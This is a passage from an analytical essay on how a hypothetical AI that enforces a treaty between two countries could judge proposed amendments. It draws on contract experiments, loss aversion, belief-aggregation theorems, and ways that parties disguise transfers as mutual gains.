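In these experiments nobody could change a contract after signing it. If a contract can be rewritten, people might stop treating it as a promise, and a strong party's request for new terms might not surprise anyone. The published version of that last study, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), tests this with 692 students across three conditions. In the revision condition, once both sides knew the seller's cost, the buyer could discard the contract and set a new price. The seller couldn't veto the change and could respond only by supplying low quality.

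| What the buyer did with a rigid contract | How often sellers supplied low quality |
|---|---|
| Left it alone when the cost was low | about 6 percent |
| Raised the price so that trade was possible when the cost was high | 15 percent |
| Cut the price when the cost was low, to keep more of the gain | 52 percent |

The 6 percent is the same rate as in the condition without revision. Sellers knew that the buyer could raise the price at any time, and they didn't resent a buyer who kept to the deal. Raising the price to make trade possible resembles a Pareto-improving amendment, and cutting it resembles a redistributive one. This is the closest laboratory parallel to the distinction that the no-loss rule draws, and sellers drew it too. They reacted the same way to cuts below the bottom of a flexible range, delivering low quality in 55 percent of cases.

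Price cuts were rare, at 4 percent of rigid contracts and 6 percent of flexible ones when the cost was low, so these figures come from several dozen cases. Buyers seem to have understood that a cut was rarely worthwhile. Low quality cost a buyer 40, so a rise in its frequency from 6 to 52 percent cost about 18 on average. The auction had usually brought the price within a few points of the minimum allowed, so a cut could gain little.

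The sellers in the 15 percent had gained from the change. At the average revised price of 97.6, a seller with a cost of 80 made 17.6 and the buyer made 42.4, compared with 10 each for not trading. The sellers received about a fifth of the surplus over not trading, and some of them minded. Fehr and colleagues suggest that revising a rigid contract turns it into a flexible one, which again leaves room for different ideas of what is fair. An AI that accepted (70, 50) might see some of the same resentment in South, even though South had lost nothing.

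### The same fallback, with and without a contract

Bartling and Schmidt (2015), in *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*, designed an experiment to test whether old terms matter beyond deciding what each side gets if talks fail. Their working paper, *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (2012), describes the experiment in detail.

A buyer needs a delivery next week but doesn't yet know on which day. Delivery is worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other day. Wednesday is the most likely day, so the seller quotes a price for Wednesday, and the buyer accepts or walks away. Then both learn the right day and what it would cost the seller to deliver on it. If it isn't Wednesday, the seller can offer to switch days for a higher price. If the buyer refuses, the seller delivers on Wednesday at the old price.

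Other pairs made no initial contract and met only after everything was known. The experimenters gave each of these pairs the same fallback payoffs that a pair in the first group had created for itself. The sums, the options and the consequences of refusal were identical in both groups. A purely selfish seller in either group would ask for nearly all of the extra 50.

Sellers with no contract asked for an average markup of 27.0, while sellers who had signed one asked for 14.9, or 45 percent less. About 21 percent of sellers with a contract switched the day for no extra money, nearly always when the new day cost them no more than Wednesday, compared with 9 percent of sellers without one. Buyers with a contract were also less tolerant, rejecting 10 of 171 markups of 25 or less, while buyers without one rejected 1 of 77. Overall rejection rates were similar because sellers with a contract asked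 for less.

In another group, sellers first competed for the contract. Competition drove the Wednesday price down from 64.3 to 24.8, and sellers made up for it afterward by asking for an average markup of 35.6. Sellers in a matching group, with the same fallback payoffs but no contract, asked for even more, but the gap between the two groups was no wider than it had been without competition. That gap fits poorly with the finding by Fehr and colleagues that competition gives a contract much of its force. The markups also suggest that a party that gets a poor deal at signing will push harder at the first opportunity to renegotiate, which is a practical reason not to start from (90, 10).

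The experiment shows that having agreed to something changes behavior even when the payoffs stay the same. It doesn't test the old terms against the breakdown outcome, because the seller carries out the old contract if talks fail. In North's case the two differ, since its fallback is 70 and the old terms give it 50. The revision experiment comes closer, because the buyer could override the agreed price and sellers still treated that price as theirs.

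### Losses that block good changes

Attachment to old terms protects a weaker party, but it can also stop both parties from improving their deal. In *Loss Aversion and Inefficient Renegotiation*, Herweg and Schmidt (2013) explain how loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, can block such improvements. In their model, a loss of L counts as (1 + λ)L, where λ > 0. Each side compares a proposed change with the old contract and counts payments and benefits separately, so a payment counts as a loss even if it buys something worth more.

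Suppose a new method would give North 30 more units a year and impose 10 units of cost on South. The total rises by 20, so there should be a deal. With λ = 1, South feels the cost of 10 as 20 and won't agree for less than a payment of 20. North feels a payment of 20 as a loss of 40, which is more than the 30 it would gain. They keep the old method. In general, if a change is worth Δv to one side and costs the other Δc, they can agree to it only if

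Δv ≥ (1 + λ)² Δc.

With λ = 1, the benefit has to be four times the cost. Herweg and Schmidt cite a review of 45 studies in which the median result corresponds to a λ of about 0.6. At that value, the benefit has to be about 2.6 times the cost, and North and South would only barely reach a deal. Classic experiments with coffee mugs gave values of λ between 1 and 1.3.

The model also predicts that parties will leave a contract unchanged over a wide range of conditions. In one example, the contract specifies 1 unit, which is initially the best quantity to trade. With λ = 1, the parties keep trading 1 unit unless the best quantity rises above 4 or falls below one-quarter. Even beyond those points, they adjust too little.

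This is a reason for a guarantor AI not to rely on the principals' consent alone. They may veto (60, 60) if they are shown a list of losses and compensating payments. They might agree if the AI handled the payments itself and showed each country only the result, 60 units instead of 50, so that neither experienced any part of the change as a loss. But the principals would then have to trust the AI's accounts, and a country might reasonably want to inspect them.

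Theorists disagree about which baseline people use. In Herweg and Schmidt's model, people use the continuation baseline, comparing a proposal with what the old contract would yield in the conditions that have arisen. After a drought, North and South would each measure from 40. Frydlinger and Hart assume that people keep measuring from a normal year, so each side would still measure from something near 50 and expect the other to make up the difference. If Frydlinger and Hart are right, an AI that correctly applies the continuation baseline can still expect complaints from both sides in every bad year.

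### What people accept and what they should get

These experiments are good evidence that old terms shape what people will accept. An AI that allowed (80, 20) should expect South to hold back whatever the AI can't enforce, such as prompt reports, careful maintenance or help with inspections. A calculation that counted only the 100 units would leave this out. If South's resentment did North enough harm, (80, 20) could be a bad deal for North as well.

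These experiments are much weaker evidence that the old terms are the right standard. In the Zurich auctions, the rigid contracts that sellers accepted calmly gave buyers an average of 97 and sellers 20 when costs were low. Fehr and colleagues conclude that competition let buyers escape blame for an outcome their own choice of contract helped produce. People may accept an unequal deal because of how it came about, and South might do the same if it had signed in a hurry while other countries competed for its place.

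The theory also ties people's sense of entitlement to whatever contract is in force. If South signed (80, 20) under threat, and the new terms affected people as the old ones had, South would measure its gains and losses from 20, and North would feel entitled to 80. Any reason to prefer the first bargain to its replacement therefore has to come from outside the psychology, for instance from the fact that the countries agreed to the first bargain as equals.

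Treaties also differ from these experiments. The participants were students who dealt anonymously with changing partners for about two hours and earned around 60 Swiss francs in Zurich or 25 euros in Munich. A state deals with the same few rivals for decades, and the government that complains about a treaty is often not the one that signed it. A new government might feel less bound by its predecessor's bargain. It might also have voters who regard every concession as a national humiliation, which would make the old terms harder to change than they were in the experiments. Companies that build AI have lawyers and boards to restrain their resentment, though these don't always succeed. The direction of the effect probably carries over, since people still make these decisions, but the 45 percent figure applies only to the sellers in Munich.

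## Whose beliefs decide whether an amendment is a gain

Once the AI has a baseline, it still has to forecast what an amendment would bring, and the principals may forecast differently. Suppose North and South ask it to replace the (50, 50) division with a race to develop a new technology. The winner would receive all 100 units every year from then on. Each country thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so each expects an average of 80 units a year. Both want the change, and neither has threatened the other.

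Their expectations add up to 160 units, but the AI has only 100 to hand out. If North's chance of winning is p, North can expect 100p units and South 100(1 − p). North gains only if p is more than one-half and South only if it is less, so no single probability makes the race a gain for both.

An AI that relied on vetoes would approve the race. An AI that relied on its own forecast would expect one country to lose unless the odds were exactly even, in which case it would expect neither to gain.

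### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5. A duel therefore makes sense only to someone who thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths, and each man puts his own chance at 85 percent or more. Whoever wins, the two payoffs add up to −4. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that the men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that society must stop it.

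The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. His paper *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015), written in 1997, describes a poor, traditional country that could have a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and habits to replace a way of life they dislike. The rest want it because they love that way of life and expect too little traffic to threaten it. An international organization will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Everyone agrees, but Mongin says the organization shouldn't base its case for the bridge on that agreement.

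He argues that an outsider needs a reason to endorse a group's choice. A bare preference isn't a reason, so the outsider has to rely on the members' reasons. If those contradict each other, the outsider has no reason to endorse or oppose the choice, so spurious unanimity doesn't count for or against the bridge.

Buchanan and Tullock, who took unanimous consent as the only evidence that a change harms nobody, would presumably object. Their view works well when people differ in taste. If North prefers wheat and South prefers fish, a swap can please both without either being mistaken. But in the race, at least one country must have overestimated its chances, so the countries' consent can't show that both will gain.

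Such agreements are also easy to find. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, they exist whenever two people hold different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. North and South always have such a pair, because each wants the larger share. If they disagree about anything the AI can observe, they can design a bet on it that both would want.

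### The no-betting test

Refusing every amendment on which the principals' forecasts differ would block a lot of useful deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a narrower test. A change passes if:

- everyone it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs, and
- some single set of probabilities exists under which everyone it affects would still prefer it.

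In their example, Agnes needs $1 million for a start-up that would earn $10 million if it succeeded. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, puts it at 30 percent and supplies the million in return for half of the profit. His expected gain, in millions of dollars, is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. The deal passes because it doesn't depend on their disagreement: it would suit both of them if they shared either estimate. Similarly, South could pay North to cover its losses in a drought even if they disagreed about how likely a drought was.

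A pure bet can never pass if everyone shares one set of probabilities. Suppose each person starts with a guaranteed amount and the amendment only moves money between them. Their expected gains must add up to zero, so they can't all expect to gain. Risk aversion would only make the bet less attractive.

The test is useful to a guarantor AI because nobody has to report their beliefs. The AI needs only the payoffs in each possible future, so it could check the race without knowing how confident North really was.

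The test is easier to get around when a proposal combines a bet with something useful. Suppose North and South ask to adopt the better method of production and race for all 120 units. If both thought the race was even, each would expect 60 units instead of 50, so the proposal passes. The AI can avoid this by splitting the proposal, as it did with the mixed amendment. Once it adopts the method at (60, 60), the race fails the test because it adds nothing. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that a bet that would otherwise fail can pass if somebody adds a far-fetched possibility in which everyone prospers. The AI would therefore have to be careful about which futures it counts.

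In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) suggest a stricter version, in which everyone must gain according to each party's beliefs. This blocks the race for 120 units, since North thinks South would average only 24. But it also blocks some reasonable investments. If Agnes had put the chance of success at 10 percent, she would have expected Barry to lose money, and the deal would fail even though Barry wanted it and she risked nothing.

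Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, look for waste instead. They describe a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow contained natural down. Each was 90 percent sure of being right and staked $100. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each therefore expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but the only certain result was a ruined pillow. Under their criterion, an outcome is inefficient if, for every mixture of the parties' beliefs, some alternative would be better for everyone. The pillow bet is inefficient under this criterion. A race between North and South, who are indifferent to risk, is not inefficient if it uses up no resources, but it would be if each country spent 10 units a year preparing for it.

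### Should the AI stop a bet that both want?

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences*, questions whether society has any grounds for stopping two investors who knowingly bet on their different beliefs, if the bet harms nobody else. He also doubts that enforcers could tell such trades from useful ones like hedging.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* makes the problem sharper. The paper lists three conditions that a consistent regulator should meet:

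- It doesn't object to trades between people with identical beliefs.
- If it doesn't object to several unrelated trades of that kind, it doesn't object to them in combination.
- If it doesn't object to two unrelated trades in combination, it doesn't object to either one alone.

Only a policy of allowing everything meets all three conditions. An AI that accepted the race only when it came with the better method would break the last one. This proves that any screen for bets will sometimes give inconsistent verdicts, but not that those verdicts would do more harm than the bets.

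Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restricting bets most compelling when institutions manage other people's money. They would be troubled by a pension fund that offered its members half the market's return because its managers had adopted unusually optimistic beliefs. The governments of North and South would likewise be betting their citizens' income. A guarantor AI has a further reason to refuse the race: the loser would get nothing from the bargain and would have a strong reason to break it. That reason doesn't apply to small bets the countries make from their own treasuries, and the AI can leave those alone.

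Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test might also be too strict for people who can't settle on a single probability. States facing a new technology are often in that position.

### What each side knows

Some disagreements about the future disappear when people share what they know, so the AI should encourage them to do so before it judges an amendment. Mongin illustrates this with an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks them both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even.

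Suppose 5 percent of the balls are white. Someone who has drawn a white ball is 95 percent sure that the other person drew a black one, and so that the total is odd. If both say "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two and they are both wrong. If they had heard each other's answers, they would have worked it out too.

An amendment can go wrong in the same way. Suppose North and South want to build a plant that can run with one faulty half but not with two. Each has secretly found a fault in its own half and assumes the other half is sound, so both vote to build it. Their beliefs differ, but the amendment passes the no-betting test because both would want the plant if they shared the belief that it would work. An AI that had seen both inspection reports would know that the plant won't work. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that unanimous preferences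 can conflict with what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information.

Mongin cites the game theorist Robert Aumann, who proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. So if North and South have told each other everything and still disagree, they must have started from different probabilities, or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

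### Weights that follow the better forecast

Principals who still hold different beliefs after discussion may want the bargain to account for those differences from the start. An AI that merged their beliefs into one forecast, and their values into one weighted sum, would sometimes reject changes that all of them wanted. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) reviews earlier theorems showing that when people's beliefs differ, a planner of this kind can respect every unanimous preference only by letting one person dictate. Mongin, who proved one of these theorems, would drop the requirement to respect every unanimous preference, while Critch keeps that requirement and drops the single forecast.

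In his theorem, which also appears in *Servant of Many Masters*, two principals with different beliefs choose a policy for a machine before it starts work. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on their interests at that point. Let L₁ and L₂ be the probabilities that each principal's original beliefs gave to everything the machine has since observed, given what the machine did. Let E₁ and E₂ be the payoffs that each principal's beliefs now predict for that principal from a possible action. A policy is Pareto optimal, by the principals' own expectations, if and only if the machine always chooses an action that maximizes

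w₁L₁E₁ + w₂L₂E₂.

The reason is fairly simple. Each expected payoff in the weighted sum that a Pareto optimal policy maximizes is itself a sum over everything that might happen, in which each possible history counts in proportion to the probability that the principal gave it. Once a history has happened, the principal who thought it more likely therefore has more at stake in it. We can divide both terms by their total and write principal 1's new weight as

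w₁L₁ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂).

Suppose North and South start with equal weights, and the AI observes an event that North had given a probability of 0.9 and South 0.3. North's weight becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and South's becomes 0.25. The arithmetic is the same as updating a belief with Bayes' rule, but these weights measure how much each side's interests count. They aren't evidence that North's values are better.

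The result is a standing bet between the principals. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a cake. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, all of it is worth 30, and none of it is worth 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed pair of weights can produce this policy, because fixed weights would always favor the same person or always split the cake.

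The policy fails the no-betting test because no shared probability of red would make both prefer it. One would prefer it only if the chance of red were above two-thirds, and the other only if it were below one-third. So Gilboa and colleagues would not count the policy that Critch's theorem recommends at signing as an improvement. The theorem is correct, but "Pareto optimal" here means that nobody could do better by their own forecast without someone else doing worse by theirs.

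How much a shift in weight matters depends on how the countries value units. If both value them logarithmically, maximizing the weighted sum gives each country a share equal to its weight. If both are indifferent to risk, the AI gives everything to the country with the larger weight. The table assumes that the AI keeps making observations to which North assigned a probability of 0.9 and South 0.3.

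| Observations so far | Weights (North, South) | Units if both value them logarithmically | Units if both are indifferent to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.5 | (50, 50) | Any full division |
| One | 0.75, 0.25 | (75, 25) | (100, 0) |
| Two | 0.9, 0.1 | (90, 10) | (100, 0) |
| Three | about 0.96, 0.04 | about (96, 4) | (100, 0) |

The last column is the race for all 100 units again.

### Carrying out a bet and adding one

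Suppose the original terms include Critch's rule, both countries value units logarithmically, and the first observation has favored North. South asks the AI to keep the split at (50, 50). The terms in force now give North 75 units, so South is asking for a redistributive amendment. If the AI kept the shares equal because the shift looked like a transfer to the strong, the AI would be the one changing the deal.

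Now suppose the terms just give each side half. North points out that its forecasts have been better and asks for 75 units. The AI should refuse this amendment because it is redistributive. North never staked anything on those forecasts, and if they had been worse than South's, North would still have kept its 50 units.

The countries might also agree, years after signing, to add Critch's rule for future observations. That amendment is a bet, so an AI that used the no-betting test would refuse it, though it would carry out such a bet if it were in the original terms. The two cases differ because refusing to honor an old bet takes something from a winner who risked its own share to get it, while refusing a new one takes nothing from either side. Principals who want to be free to make such bets later can say so in the original terms.

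*Servant of Many Masters* suggests that making these bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, because each side finds the contract more attractive. It adds that the principals must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. After three bad forecasts, South would get about 4 units a year, less than the 10 it would get if the bargain collapsed. South would then leave if it could, and North would lose its winnings.

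The theorem doesn't prevent this. Critch notes that the theorem ignores what each player could get without a deal. The drafters could set a floor, such as 20 units, below which no bet can push either country. If the AI is strong enough to hold South to the terms, the bargain can survive without a floor, but South's people would live on 4 units a year because their government once misjudged some probabilities. That would defeat the purpose of signing early as insurance against falling behind.

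The drafters would also have to write down both sides' forecasts at signing, since nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterward. Critch warns that players may have incentives to misreport their beliefs. The bets should leave out events that a principal can bring about, or North could stake its share on its own growth and then win the bet by growing.

### When a principal's preferences change

The AI has some ground for questioning beliefs, because they can be wrong. Gilboa and colleagues hold that tastes can't be wrong, but tastes can change. Suppose the original terms have the AI clear forest in South for farmland, which provides 5 of South's 50 units. South's people now value the forest more than those 5 units and want the clearing to stop. North is unaffected. The amendment is a loss of 5 units by the values South held when it signed, but a gain by its present values. An AI that used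 the old values would reject the amendment to protect South, even though South wants it.

Present values work only if the AI uses them to rate both the amendment and the terms in force. It can't compare a country's rating of its position today with its rating at signing, because the scale of a utility is arbitrary. If South rated its 50 units at 50 points at signing and has since become harder to please, it might rate them at 40 now. An AI that compared the two ratings would conclude that South had lost something and might be owed compensation, so South could gain a claim on North just by changing its tastes.

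Present values are also open to influence. North might spend years persuading South's people that large countries deserve large shares, until they sincerely preferred (80, 20). The AI could ask instead what South would want on reflection, with good information and without pressure. Mongin similarly distinguishes what people prefer from what is good for them, giving the example of preferring to keep smoking when stopping would be better on the whole. But an AI that acts on its own idea of what South would want after reflection is substituting its own judgment for South's.

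The AI could use reflection in a more limited way, to delay amendments. It could require South to confirm a change after several years and a public debate, with the longest wait for irreversible changes. It would never use its view of South's deeper wishes to impose an amendment that South currently rejects.

### Who speaks for a principal

This assumes that somebody can say what South wants. Under international law, a treaty binds the state whoever governs it. Under the Vienna Convention, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers count as representing their country in making treaties. A state can disown their consent on the ground that it broke domestic law only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

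A guarantor AI probably needs to check more than who holds office. A general who seized power in South with North's help could sign (80, 20) within a week, and an AI that checked nothing else would accept it. An AI that also counted units for itself would refuse, but it couldn't do this for a change like the end of forest clearing, whose value depends on what South's people want. The original terms could require every amendment, including any change to this requirement, to pass a vote in parliament and a referendum.

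The principals can also merge. If two companies share an AI and one buys the other, a single board controls both votes. This does no harm if the owners are the only people with a stake. But if the terms included a promise to the second company's workers, the AI should ask them before it accepts a change to that promise.

A principal can also break up. Suppose South splits into East and West, with 25 units each, and North proposes 70 for itself, 30 for West and none for East. West would sign on behalf of the old South. The AI can prevent this by treating each successor as a principal with its own share to protect. The split shouldn't raise their combined share above South's original 50 units, or any country could enlarge its share by dividing itself on paper.

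## Transfers disguised as mutual gains

A country that divides itself on paper to enlarge its share exploits the way the AI counts. Countries can also exploit the no-loss test through disguised transfers, which pass the test as presented but move value or power from one principal to another. The AI refuses any open request for South's units, so North has a strong reason to look for a disguised transfer.

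### A shared gain with a transfer attached

North's mixed proposal of (80, 40) obviously put South below 50. Suppose North instead offers a package that adopts the better method, splits the 120 units equally, and gives North a fishing ground that earns South 8 units a year. The result is (68, 52), so the package passes. But the method would give (60, 60) without the fishing ground, and handing over the fishing ground is purely a transfer. A package can conceal a transfer of up to 10 units in this way.

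Company law has the same problem. Managers draft changes to a company's charter, which sets out the shareholders' rights, and shareholders can only vote yes or no. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk argued in *Limiting Contractual Freedom in Corporate Law* (1989) that the case for letting founders write whatever charter they like doesn't extend to later amendments. Someone with a small holding has little reason to study an amendment, so shareholders may approve one that costs them money. *Amending Corporate Charters and Bylaws* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that a party to an ordinary contract can hurt the other side by ending it, while a shareholder who sells does the company no direct harm. South also lacks this leverage if the AI won't let it leave.

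Since 1992, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required companies to give shareholders a separate vote on "each separate matter". The hedge fund Greenlight Capital used this rule against Apple in 2013, after Apple put four changes to its articles into a single vote. One would have ended the board's power to issue preferred shares, which carry extra rights, without asking shareholders. Greenlight opposed this change because it wanted Apple to use that power to return money to investors. But it supported at least two of the others, so it couldn't vote either way without misstating its view.

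In *Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc* (2013), Judge Richard Sullivan blocked the vote five days before the shareholders' meeting. Apple argued that all four changes favored shareholders. Sullivan answered that shareholders, not boards, decide what favors them. Many shareholder advocates wanted boards to lose this power, so Apple may not have been disguising anything. The rule still protected Greenlight's right to judge each change separately.

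A guarantor AI can likewise judge each part of a package against the terms that would apply without it. The method passes, and the transfer of the fishing ground to North then fails because it would take South from 60 to 52. The AI has to do this before the package takes effect, because afterward the no-loss rule would forbid returning the fishing ground at North's expense.

Voting on each part of a package separately can also block honest trades. Suppose South has a harbor worth 5 units to South and 12 to North, and North has a forest worth 5 to North and 12 to South. Swapping them raises both from 50 to 57, but each half of the swap is a transfer and would fail alone. So the AI should split a package only if the remaining parts would still leave nobody below the baseline. This rule can also fail. If the 8 units in North's package repaid what North spent on running the method, the AI would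 wrongly remove them, because North would still be above 50 without them.

North could also refuse to adopt the method unless it gets the fishing ground. The US rule applies even to matters that a company has made conditional on each other, so shareholders can see what they would give up for a change, but they may still have to give it up to get the change.

### Power in place of income

Suppose North offers to raise both countries' incomes, to (55, 52), in exchange for sole control of the system that monitors their armed forces. Both incomes rise, so the offer passes. But North could then arm without anyone noticing. Suppose that within a year it could get 65 units by leaving the bargain, and the AI could no longer stop it. The smallest concession that keeps North in the bargain changes the incomes to (65, 42), so South gets 52 units in the first year and 42 in each later year. With a discount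 factor of 0.9, that is worth an average of 0.1 × 52 + 0.9 × 42 = 43 units a year, 7 fewer than South has now.

If North uses its advantage with probability r, the offer is worth 52 − 9r to South, which is below 50 when r is more than about 22 percent.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models where such concessions lead. Each year, one state proposes a division of territory and another accepts it or fights. The territory each holds one year determines its odds of winning a war the next. As long as those odds change smoothly with territory, the states never fight. The proposing state asks each year for just enough to leave the other indifferent between accepting and fighting.

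The outcome depends on how much strength each piece of territory adds. The table applies Fearon's formulas to a case where North makes the proposals and South starts with half the territory. Both sides are indifferent to risk and have a discount factor of 0.9, and a war would cost South half the annual value of the whole territory.

| What 1 percent more territory adds to North's chance of winning, near an even split | Where the demands lead |
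|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | They shrink, and the division settles near (60, 40) |
| 1 point | South loses half a percent of the territory each year and disappears after 100 years |
| 2 points | South disappears after about 36 years |

Fearon finds much the same pattern when the states bargain in other ways. He also shows that they may fight if a single concession, such as a foothold across a mountain range, would suddenly make one side much stronger. Sole control of monitoring seems closer to that foothold than to a small slice of land.

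So the AI should count control as part of each country's payoff, by estimating what the country could get in a later breakdown or renegotiation. This requires guessing how North will behave, and North will say it has no plans to arm. Nearly every amendment also shifts power a little, because income buys weapons, so an AI that refused every such shift would block most growth. It would be more practical to list a few powers that must stay shared, including monitoring, and to offer North an amendment that gives both countries the same incomes without giving North control. North may have a good reason to decline, for instance if the extra income comes from having a single operator, in which case the AI could offer to be that operator.

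### A baseline that the proposer has lowered

The continuation baseline, which is what the current terms would yield if left alone, works well after a drought but badly when a principal causes the damage. Suppose North slows its factories until the total falls to 80 and each country gets 40. North then offers to restore full production if the division becomes (57, 43). Compared with (40, 40), North gains 17 units and South gains 3, but South loses 7 compared with what the terms gave it before North interfered.

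In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, each side announces its demands and what it will do if the two sides' demands clash, and may commit to some of this beforehand. Each side therefore chooses its fallback with the deal in mind, and a guarantor AI should expect its principals to do the same.

The AI can ignore any harm the proposer caused and calculate what the terms would have yielded without it. If a drought had destroyed 10 of the missing units and North had held back the other 10, the baseline would be 45 for each country, half of 90, and (57, 43) would still fail.

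Refusing the offer doesn't restore production, though, and while South waits it gets 40 units a year instead of the 43 it would get by accepting. If the AI distributes the output, it can make North bear the whole loss by dividing the 80 units as (30, 50). North then loses 20 units a year by slowing the factories, and South loses nothing. If the AI can't do that, North's result depends on how long the AI holds out. North gives up 10 units a year during the slowdown and hopes to gain 7 a year afterward. It recovers its loss during the second year of the new terms if the AI gives in after one year, but needs more than 14 years if the AI holds out for ten.

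Establishing who caused the harm is harder. North might skip maintenance and let output fall by 4 units a year for five years, which would look like aging machinery. The AI could compare North's factories with similar ones in South, but North could always point to some difference between them.

### Costs that only one side knows

Suppose North reports that the shared machinery is failing and that, without a repair, the total will fall to 70 units a year. North can do the work for 20 units a year, and the countries would share the other 80 equally. South would get 40 instead of 35, so the AI approves. But the repair costs North only 8 units, and only North knows whether the machinery is failing. In the table, North's payoff includes what it keeps from overcharging.

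| Condition of the machinery | No repair | Repair at its true cost | Repair at North's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | (35, 35) | (46, 46) | (52, 40) |
| Sound | (50, 50) | (46, 46) | (52, 40) |

If the machinery is failing, South still gains from the repair, though it pays too much. The Petrofac rescue plan had a similar problem because its new money was overpriced. If the machinery is sound, South loses 10 units and North gains 2, because the countries waste 8 on the repair. South would have lost less by giving North the 2 units openly, but the AI would have refused that.

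Coate and Morris (1995), in *On The Form Of Transfers To Special Interests*, explain why politicians make the same kind of wasteful choice. Economists of the Chicago school expected competition for votes to make politicians favor special interests in the cheapest way, while the Virginia school, which grew out of Buchanan and Tullock's work, expected them to prefer "sneaky" methods. In Coate and Morris's model, some politicians want to enrich a special interest, and voters can't tell which ones. A politician who handed the group cash would reveal this aim and risk losing the next election. Public projects that enrich the group sometimes benefit everyone too, so a politician can support a wasteful one without revealing that aim.

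The disguise works only if voters are unsure both whether the project is useful and whether the politician is biased. If they knew the project was useless, they would recognize the favor. If they already knew the politician was biased, the politician would have no reputation to protect and might as well use cash.

This is an objection to the no-loss rule itself, because a rule that refuses open transfers but approves claimed improvements encourages North to waste 8 units to gain 2. In the example, an AI that can't check North's claim should approve the repair for South's sake only if it thinks the machinery is at least two-thirds likely to be failing.

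An independent valuation reduces the problem. The AI could have outside engineers inspect the machinery and price the repair, or let South do the work for the 20 units that North asked for. If 20 is the true cost, North has little reason to object. But North may be the only country with the necessary skills, inspectors may depend on North's data, and every year of delay does harm if the machinery really is failing.

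*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) shows that a mediator can find the efficient contracts by asking each party only which of two contracts it prefers, without learning how much the party values either one. This helps when North doesn't want to reveal its finances, but North could still give false answers.

### Changes presented as corrections

Suppose the original terms give each country "half of the output". North asks the AI to record a clarification that output means whatever is left after each country recovers what it spends guarding its factories. North spends 12 units on this and South spends nothing. If total output is 100 units, the AI would return 12 to North and divide the other 88 equally, so North would receive 56 and South 44, even though the text would still promise each country half.

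The AI can treat any new reading of a clause as an amendment if it changes what a principal receives under the clause as the AI has applied it so far. The AI should also ask what the proposer would lose if it refused. Apple told the court that its other changes were mainly technical, but also that delaying one of them would be a serious financial burden on the company and its shareholders. Sullivan pointed out that the two arguments conflicted. Similarly, a clarification worth 6 units a year to North changes more than the wording.

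Some genuine corrections also move units. If a typing error gave South 60 units instead of the agreed 50, fixing it would take 10 units from South, but the AI should still fix it. To tell genuine corrections from disguised transfers, the AI needs good evidence of what the countries meant when they signed. The drafters could provide it by adding worked examples to the terms, showing what each country would receive in various situations, though the examples won't cover every situation.

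### Many small changes

An AI can't estimate payoffs exactly, so it will probably have to ignore very small losses. Suppose it ignores any loss below 1 unit. Over ten years, North proposes 30 minor changes, such as a later delivery date or a new way of rounding figures, and each moves 0.9 units from South to North. The AI approves them all, which moves 27 units in total and makes the division (77, 23).

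An AI that measured losses against what each party would get if the bargain broke down would approve much larger transfers. In Fearon's model, every demand leaves the weaker state at least as well off as fighting would, including the demand that eliminates it.

The AI can instead keep a running total of each country's small losses. It should record losses separately from gains. Otherwise, North could wait until the better method had raised South to 60 units and then reduce it back to 50 in small steps. Honest mistakes should mostly cancel out over time, while North's changes all go in the same direction. If the AI's honest errors have a standard deviation of half a unit per change, the total error after 30 changes has a standard deviation of about 2.7 units. A limit of 6 units would stop an honest series of changes less than 3 percent of the time, but it would stop North at its seventh change.

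North could still take almost 6 units before reaching the limit. It could also make its changes small enough to look like chance, although that would slow it down. As in the dispute over Scotland's grant, the longer the account runs, the harder it gets to estimate what South would have received without the changes.

### Can language models recognize one-sided terms?

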